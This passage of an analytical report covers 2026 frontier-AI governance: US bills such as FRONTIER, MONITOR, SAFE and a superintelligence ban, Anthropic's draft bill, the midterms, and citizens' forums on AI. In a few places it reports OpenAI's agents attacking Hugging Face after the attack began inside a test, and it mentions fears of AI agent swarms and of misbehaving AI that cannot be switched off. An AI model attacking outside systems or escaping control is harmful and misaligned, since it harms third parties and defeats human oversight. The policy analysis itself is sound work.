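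On this timetable, an auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. The company also hires the auditor, writes the standards and supplies the board committee that reviews the result. The public can take part through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October. According to Crowell & Moring, it will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, and report within 120 days. The accord gives the consumers and outside groups no means of enforcing anything.

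The international equivalent is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call could spread information between companies and governments, but it leaves companies with all the decisions they make now.

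### Four bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that three of the main bills on frontier AI have a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan leads the revised FRONTIER Act, and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy.

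The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the most advanced AI development. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
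| **Who sets the standard** | Congress sets a general duty to limit catastrophic risk, and developers write their own plans | The new regulator | The Commerce Department | Congress bans superintelligence, and a regulator writes rules for other advanced AI |
| **Who tests** | Private verifiers with a government licence | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | The new department polices the industry |
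| **Who can block a model** | The Commerce Secretary | The regulator, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary | Congress, through the ban |
| **Who can appeal or sue** | Developers, in the ordinary courts | Developers, in the ordinary courts | Developers, and outsiders harmed by a model's unintended actions | Defendants, at trial |
| **Where the public enters** | Published information, and stronger state laws | Stronger state laws | Liability claims, and stronger state laws | Through Congress, which alone could lift the ban |

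The entries on appeals for FRONTIER and MONITOR are based on general American law, which lets a company challenge an agency's final decision in court unless a statute prevents it. The sponsors of SAFE explicitly promise due process and civil penalties in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If courts decided that releasing a model is a form of speech, a licensing law like MONITOR would probably also need to set clear criteria, require quick decisions and make the government justify each refusal.

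FRONTIER gives private bodies the largest role. It would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves unreliable. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promoted this approach, welcomes the plan but wants the government to be able to act earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent. Competition could improve the tests, but if developers can choose their verifier, it could also reward the most lenient one. The threat of losing the licence would then have to keep verifiers honest.

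MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Companies would still need permission from officials, but they would know which law the officials were applying.

SAFE gives a government agency the widest powers. The Commerce Department's testing centre could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The centre has a $10 million budget and would need far more staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an agency can enforce this kind of requirement only as far as its capacity allows. But it also suggests that, with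 roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

SAFE's powers would begin in an awkward order. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. A single official could therefore halt a model before most of the bill's standards and tests applied.

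The ban leaves much less to officials' discretion, though someone would still have to decide when a model counts as superintelligent. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the target as AI that can exceed human capabilities, and quotes Casar as wanting to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A model could meet the first description but not the second. The definition matters because Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

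Two narrower bills would give more power to security agencies. The American AI Security Act would require developers to show models to the NSA for 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and generally to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the company could release the model. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but it would also let models through when the agency was too understaffed to finish in time.

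The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after an incident. Companies that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it.

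### How the bills changed

FRONTIER grew out of a 269-page draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Two software and technology trade associations supported it. Consumer and civil liberties groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, attacked the clause overriding state laws.

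The bill that followed in July had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would still override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

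By early December, all three regulatory bills left stronger state laws in place. Opponents of federal override had therefore won an important point, whether because of their letters, the alarm in September or the election. The win had a drawback, because Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revised version.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a different proposal, a draft that Anthropic's representatives were showing lawmakers in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could intervene. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would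 also override certain state laws, including California's.

Officials had kept Anthropic's newest models offline for nineteen days, so the company had good reason to want a judge involved. A citizen who distrusts the administration might want one too. The high threshold is harder to defend, since an agency would have to wait until disaster was close before acting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. All three bills under consideration in December gave the government more freedom to act than Anthropic had proposed.

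### Why majority support produced so little law

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, although most Americans had wanted more regulation for at least several months. Party control best explains this. Republicans held both chambers for two years, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they mostly focused on supporting innovation. Trump opposed anything that might slow the industry.

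The states offer a rough comparison. Illinois has now joined California and New York in having a frontier safety law, and Democrats governed all three states when they acted. Voters in those states cared more about other issues, as they did nationally, and the industry lobbied and spent money there too. Three states are too few to prove the point, and they differ from the country in other ways, but they show that legislators can overcome those obstacles.

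Congressional procedure also slowed the legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the June draft, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into eleven bills and sent the safety provisions to a different committee from most of the others. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor.

AI's low salience among voters probably contributed to the delay, because a member of Congress who ignored the issue in the spring of 2026 was unlikely to lose many votes over it. The effect of campaign money is harder to assess. The largest industry network wanted a federal law that overrode state laws, so its spending may have prolonged the argument over state law more than it prevented any law at all. Anthropic's money supported the other side.

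Fear of losing to China has blocked some measures and helped others. The AI measure with perhaps the best chance of passing before the end of the year would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House leaders of both parties wanted such restrictions in the annual defence bill after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. Republicans and Democrats could agree more easily on keeping AI chips from China than on limiting American companies.

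Finally, some opponents distrust whoever would run the regulator. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". The shutdown of Anthropic's models supports this worry, though "inevitably" is too strong. But the shutdown also undermines the conclusion that Congress should not legislate, because officials created a choke point without a new statute. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal could restrain those officials.

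### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% called them a "crucial or major factor".

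That looks very different from the 6% who named AI among their top two issues in Jain's poll in the spring. Some of the gap may reflect a real change after the events of the summer and September, but much of it could come from how the questions were asked. A voter can call five issues major factors but can choose only two as the most important. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so someone angry about an electricity bill or a building site would count even if they had never thought about superintelligence.

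Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, deciding the matter directly rather than through a legislature or expert panel. William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, won a House seat after campaigning mainly against a local data centre, and he also called for a pause in AI development. The ballot measures restrict where and on what terms companies can build, but they don't govern how companies train or test models, and a company that loses a vote in one county may build in the next.

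Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI, though the form is unclear. Even that may be slightly overstated, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and someone who voted for a Democrat because of prices has not endorsed a licensing system.

Trump could also veto the new majority's bills. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The Democrats also have not settled who should lead on AI within Congress. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

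### Where the authority went

There is some support here for the early steps of the concentration thesis, in which warnings lead to attention and then to consultation. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote on 13 September that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and had been hearing about the existential threat for years. He singled out independent monitors inside AI companies, which Amodei had just proposed. Beyer said he and his co-sponsors were seeking input on SAFE from "experts and safety leaders". A new House caucus on AI safety plans to investigate incidents using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies.

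Members of the technical elite therefore helped to set the agenda and supplied some of the remedies, but lawmakers changed the ones they borrowed. As a first step, Amodei proposed that companies let in outside evaluators. SAFE would instead put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary act on their findings. Amodei's November proposals, which included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, are closer to SAFE than Anthropic's October draft was.

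Elected officials have gained the most power from the measures already in force in the United States, and nearly all of that gain went to the president and his appointees. Congress would gain power under the superintelligence ban, which would put the most important decision into law.

Expert agencies have gained real enforcement powers in the EU but much less power in Britain and the United States. The NSA's role in the American review is an exception, though its expertise is in security and it owes that role to the president, not to warnings from AI researchers. SAFE would make the Commerce Department's testers powerful. They would come from the same small pool of specialists as the companies' staff, but they would answer to a Secretary whom Congress can question.

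The thesis may be closest to the truth in the case of private auditors. The accord, FRONTIER and MONITOR all rely on them. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits, and that this part of the debate could move quickly. This is the kind of alliance Yandle described, and it would give safety specialists paid work and a say in which models the public gets, though the public also strongly supports independent testing. Whether auditors will decide or only advise depends on who may overrule them.

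Companies have so far kept most of their power over what to train and release, but they do not seem to have kept it by warning people about AI. Under the accord, Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders helped defeat the industry-funded testing body, made the same promises as Anthropic and OpenAI and kept the same freedom. The companies' wealth and access to Trump explain this freedom better than a reputation for understanding the danger.

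Judging by this record, the warnings helped put AI safety on the agenda, and the people who issued them influenced the content of the bills. But the rules have not so far given those people the power to decide. That could change if Congress weakens the bills until they resemble Anthropic's draft, or if private audits become the only check that works.

### The case against leaving things alone

Some critics of the warnings would rather have no new rules than rules that experts and large companies helped to write. Schiff replies that when Congress does nothing, technology companies regulate themselves, as he thinks they did with social media. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he adds that a careful company cannot easily make up for missing rules, because it risks falling behind its competitors.

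If governments do not act, a handful of executives decide what to build and how much risk to accept, and everyone else is exposed to the result. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies say there is a good chance human life ends if they succeed, and he compared the situation to Russian roulette. Anyone who worries about concentrated power should therefore compare the power a proposed regulator would have with the power companies already have, and with the government's secret reviews.

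Even without federal action, state safety laws, lawsuits, customers and data-centre votes partly constrain companies. Some federal bills, including the first version of FRONTIER, would have removed some of those constraints. The case for acting also does not favour any particular law. It is compatible with Schiff's licences, Sanders's ban and the freeze on all frontier development demanded by Irreplaceable, a campaign group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

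Irreplaceable argues that a halt would give Congress enough time to write good laws. The slow start in SAFE partly supports this argument. If Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, most of its measures would begin in mid-2028. Until then, companies would decide most things themselves unless the Commerce Secretary declared an emergency.

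## What organised public deliberation adds

Polls are legislators' main evidence of what voters would accept in an AI law, but respondents may have formed their opinions in a few seconds. A *deliberative forum* is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Because members have time to learn the facts, these forums offer a rough test of how much public concern about AI rests on factual errors and how much on values.

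### How a forum works

Belgium held a forum on AI in early 2024, when it chaired the Council of the European Union. Its report, the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes these steps:

1. The organisers invited 16,200 randomly selected people. Of these, 1,170 volunteered, and the organisers chose 60 who roughly matched the population in region, language and sex, with extra places for the young. Each member received €320, and parents got free childcare.
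2. On the first weekend, members watched demonstrations of AI in 15 fields, including health, defence and the media.
3. They wrote down questions, which experts answered the next day.
4. On the second weekend, they discussed in small, changing groups what they would and would not like AI to do to society.
5. On the third weekend, they heard experts' criticism of their draft, revised it and approved nine messages almost unanimously.

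Whoever commissions a forum should end it with an official reply explaining which recommendations they will adopt and why they reject the others. In Belgium, an official promised only to pass the messages on to politicians.

A *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, measures opinion more precisely. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a representative sample answers policy questions, reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small groups, questions experts with opposing views, and then answers the same policy questions again.

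An ordinary poll can reach thousands of people, but nobody explains the issue to them first. A request for public comment attracts people who already care, and Aaronson and Moreno found that much of what they say never reaches policy. An election gives every adult a vote and its result is binding, but voters have to choose between candidates who differ on many subjects. Jillian Youngblood, who organises deliberative forums in the United States, told HeraldNet that they most resemble "fun jury duty" (*Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, 2026). Unlike juries, most forums can only advise.

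### What members asked for

The Belgian members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them. They also warned that monopolies give a few companies too much power, and suggested a robot tax to help pay for retraining. The organisers presented these messages to politicians, companies and a foundation on 25 May 2024, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). EU negotiators had already agreed the AI Act the previous December, so the panel came too late to influence its main terms.

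Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held a forum in spring 2026 after journalists revealed that nearby city officials were using ChatGPT to answer emails and draft policy. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 residents met for three weekends and received $500 each. Proposals needed 80% support in an anonymous vote to pass, and 35 did. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks. A proposal for the county to use AI to help employees, not to replace whole departments, failed with 79%, one vote short if all 29 members voted.

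The county council recognised the forum's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Councillors told KNKX they would consider turning the recommendations into law.

In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland spent four days at EPFL, a federal technical university in Lausanne. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) lists the 20 proposals they made, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. EPFL published the proposals as a basis for further debate, but no government had commissioned them.

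That same month, Stanford ran a deliberative poll with 503 people in the United States and India on AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part as industry partners. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before it completes an action.

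### Public input on how models behave

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. These exercises have mostly involved little or no discussion, which makes them closer to surveys.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles for a model from about 1,000 people (Tech Policy Press's figure). *C3AI* (2025) explains that people proposed guidelines through a voting system and researchers used the votes to select among them. The researchers then grouped and rewrote the selected guidelines by hand as a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model to follow it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that this model performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, or better. Public input therefore need not make a model less capable. But the article warns that the process is a kind of majority rule,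 which may leave minorities living with principles they rejected.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked answers to prompts OpenAI had selected. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the company's rules for model behaviour. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and differed most over political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes prompted by these differences, postponed others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility.

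In both exercises, company staff had a large say in how the public's answers were interpreted. According to the contributions list in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), four researchers from the two partner organisations turned the public's statements into principles. OpenAI admits that it never asked participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. Learning what people want is useful to a company, but it does not give the public any authority over decisions.

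### How organisers can keep control

Whoever writes the question for a public deliberation can rule out some of the answers. In 2023 the European Commission asked 150 citizens what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, point out that this left no room to ask whether to develop them at all. In 2026 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked 78 residents how digital technology and AI could support independent life in old age. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* reports that the residents proposed a chatbot for questions about care and widespread use of robots in nursing homes. They also wanted local contacts such as neighbourhood nurses, and might have put these first if the state had asked them to choose between robots and staff.

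A narrow question can be reasonable. One Snohomish member, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. Youngblood replied that they had to focus on what the county controls. But none of these forums asked its members how large a risk of catastrophe they would accept, the question of value that matters most in the dispute over AI warnings.

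Organisers can also influence members through the briefing and the choice of experts. Petit and Oleart, who attended every session of the Belgian panel, report that it began without a written briefing, though members received a reading list that included books by Microsoft's president and a co-founder of DeepMind. The more than 40 experts came mainly from research, consulting and business, with no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. When a member asked why discussions of military AI mentioned Ukraine but not Israel's use of it, a moderator cut the question short. After members criticised AI heavily in the early sessions, the organisers changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" the mood.

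The Swiss forum shows how hard it is for a sponsor to stay neutral, even when nobody complains. EPFL's AI centre organised and co-funded the forum, and one of its professors gave the introduction to AI. Members then proposed long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They may have had good reasons, since 57% of respondents to an earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. But members of a forum run by a different organisation, such as a trade union, might have proposed spending the money differently.

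The sponsor of a public deliberation can praise its results and carry on as before. Petit and Oleart found that the Commission's later strategy on virtual worlds cited the citizens mostly where they supported its arguments. Another EU panel, on democratic resilience, covered AI among other topics and delivered 23 recommendations after three sessions. A Commission vice-president replied that they "reinforce our commitment" to work already under way, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy in call to close*. Cohere's chief AI officer similarly said the Stanford results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities.

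Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", in which an institution uses citizens to make its existing policy look democratic. The charge fits the Commission's panel on virtual worlds better than Belgium's, which shows that organisers can steer a forum without fully controlling its conclusions. The Belgian members criticised monopolies despite the reading list, and the presidency acknowledged in a statement on Press Club that the AI Act did not sufficiently address their concerns about deepfakes and the environment.

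### Safeguards

Academics and outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for Stanford's forum on AI agents for balance and accuracy. In Snohomish, Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. The council had promised in advance to respond to the recommendations, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Such a promise makes it harder for a council to quietly ignore a forum, though it can still reject the recommendations.

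There is little evidence on how well these safeguards work, and some have obvious weaknesses. The Belgian panel's oversight committee of experts did not prevent the late change of speakers. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, the same outside body was to advise on the design and evaluate the process. It would therefore partly be judging its own advice. The county executive kept staff away to protect the forum's independence, so members could not question the people who would have to follow their rules. Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but members can only judge the speakers they hear and may not realise who is missing.

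Control groups are a stronger safeguard against misreading the results. In a forum on generative AI for Meta, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) compared 1,545 participants in four countries with 1,108 people who did not deliberate (*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). If support for a policy rises by ten points among participants and by four points in the control group, only six points can be an effect of the forum, because something outside it, such as a news story, moved both groups. Stanford used the same method in October 2025, when 202 Americans and another 52 people from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). However, a control group can't reveal a biased briefing, because the briefing's influence would be counted as part of the forum's effect.

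### Objections

Forums are small, and even a perfectly random sample of 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a forum's vote is not a reliable estimate of national opinion. Most people also decline the invitation. EPFL wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing and available to attend. Of those who answered, 44% had been to university, compared with 49% of the volunteers. The organisers corrected for this by giving some volunteers a better chance in the draw, and 37.5% of the final 40 had been to university. They could not correct for traits they didn't measure, and someone who gives up two weekends to discuss AI may well be unusually interested in it.

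The better argument for a small group is that it can find reasons and compromises a larger one would miss. One Snohomish group wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others argued for 5%. Few poll respondents would have thought to set a limit.

Cost is a weaker objection. The Belgian members were paid about €19,000 in total, and the Snohomish members $14,500. Staff, venues and recruitment cost more than these fees, but the two largest AI campaign networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 American primaries alone.

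Speed is a more serious problem. Snohomish County took a year to get from the council's vote to the final report. Amodei feared a dangerous swarm of AI agents within 6 to 12 months, and a government that shared his fear could not wait a year before acting. But it could hold a forum while a law was taking effect, since most of the SAFE Act's measures would take 18 months to start. A permanent forum would also be quicker to consult than one recruited from scratch. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* is based on a 2026 report that recommends a permanent forum for the United Kingdom.

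Some critics say that forums take decisions away from elected politicians, while others say that forums have no effect on the law. Maarten Demarsin, one of the Belgian organisers, told Democracy Technologies that the aim was not to replace legislators. That answers the first complaint but leaves forums open to the second. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart cite, also argues that giving power to a few randomly chosen people does not empower everyone else, who would have to defer to them blindly.

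A forum can meet both complaints by advising the whole electorate. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed it in a 2018 referendum. In Oregon, small panels of citizens have each studied a ballot measure and written a statement for other voters. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes both, along with a permanent citizens' council in East Belgium that can set its own agenda. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

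Sponsors may also hope that a forum will calm people. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that public input would align AI with society's expectations, "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". Rose works on AI at IBM but writes in a personal capacity. Easing anxiety is a good outcome if a company has removed the cause. But a company that judges a forum by how calm its members are afterwards has a reason to choose soothing speakers.

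### Whether informed people worry less

The Belgian members answered the same questions before and after the panel:

| Average score out of 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Trust in the Belgian federal government | 2.9 | 3.0 |
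| Trust in European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Citizens chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The Swiss members also reported a more favourable view of AI by the end. These results are limited evidence that people worry less as they learn more about AI, because neither the Belgian nor the Swiss report mentions a control group, and the Belgian organisers had brought in new experts specifically to counter members' criticism. Both forums also took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

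What people learn about AI probably matters more than how much they learn. The Belgian panel began with demonstrations of AI at work, which are likely to make it seem useful and under control. In Field's survey of AI specialists, those who knew the research on supervising highly capable systems were less likely to believe that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half of a forum to a briefing on AI's uses and the other half to one on its failures.

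Members who grew more favourable to AI still wanted it regulated. The Swiss forum asked for new laws, audits and a tax. In Snohomish, people on both sides moderated their views. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop all use of AI by the county and came to see its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who wanted more AI, began to give weight to its social effects. Deliberation does not change every opinion. At a workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan in December 2024, only 30% of participants changed their minds about whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

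Members also do not seem to want experts to decide for them. The Belgian panel's members ended with more confidence in ordinary citizens and about the same trust in governments, though the panel did not measure trust in experts. The Snohomish members asked for a board of independent technical experts, residents and county employees to oversee the county's AI.
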